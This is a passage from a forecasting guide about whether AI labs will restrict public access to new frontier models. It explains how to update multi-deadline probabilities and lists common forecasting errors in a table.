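Published forecasts with several deadlines are easier to update. For example, FutureSearch gave a 9% chance that OpenAI would release a model by the end of 2026 that led most major benchmarks for at least four weeks, and a 26% chance that it would do so before 30 June 2027. If nothing qualifies by the end of 2026, the chance for the following six months is (26 − 9)/(100 − 9), or about 19%. These figures can't replace an estimate for A, B or C, since a model could lead every benchmark and still be on the public API from its first day.

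C is different because it depends only on the situation on 30 June. A quiet winter lowers it slightly by making strict review less likely. A flagship preview that began on 25 June would raise it sharply, while one that ran from January to February would hardly change it.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in these forecasts show up when the forecaster changes one detail and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

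| Error | How to notice it |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a general impression of secrecy instead of the question | The number stays the same when "on day one" becomes "after 30 days" or when specialised models no longer count |
| Giving inconsistent probabilities | B is higher than A, although every release that satisfies B also satisfies A |
| Treating the labs as independent | News that the government has restricted an OpenAI model leaves the forecast for Google unchanged |
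| Counting one piece of evidence several times | The forecast rises whenever another outlet repeats the Axios report |
| Treating an internal model as a release | News that a lab is keeping a model for its own staff raises A or B |
| Treating a price or an identifier as public access | The only evidence is a pricing page, like the one OpenAI published before developers could generally use GPT-6 Astra |
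| Counting a release from before the period | Mythos 5.2 appears as a case because its 30 days end on 9 December |
| Using an old list of models | The forecast still treats GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's newest flagship |
| Turning an empty record into certainty | Meta or xAI gets exactly 0% because it has had no case since May |
| Forgetting the deadline | The forecast is the same in April as in December, with no new release to justify it |
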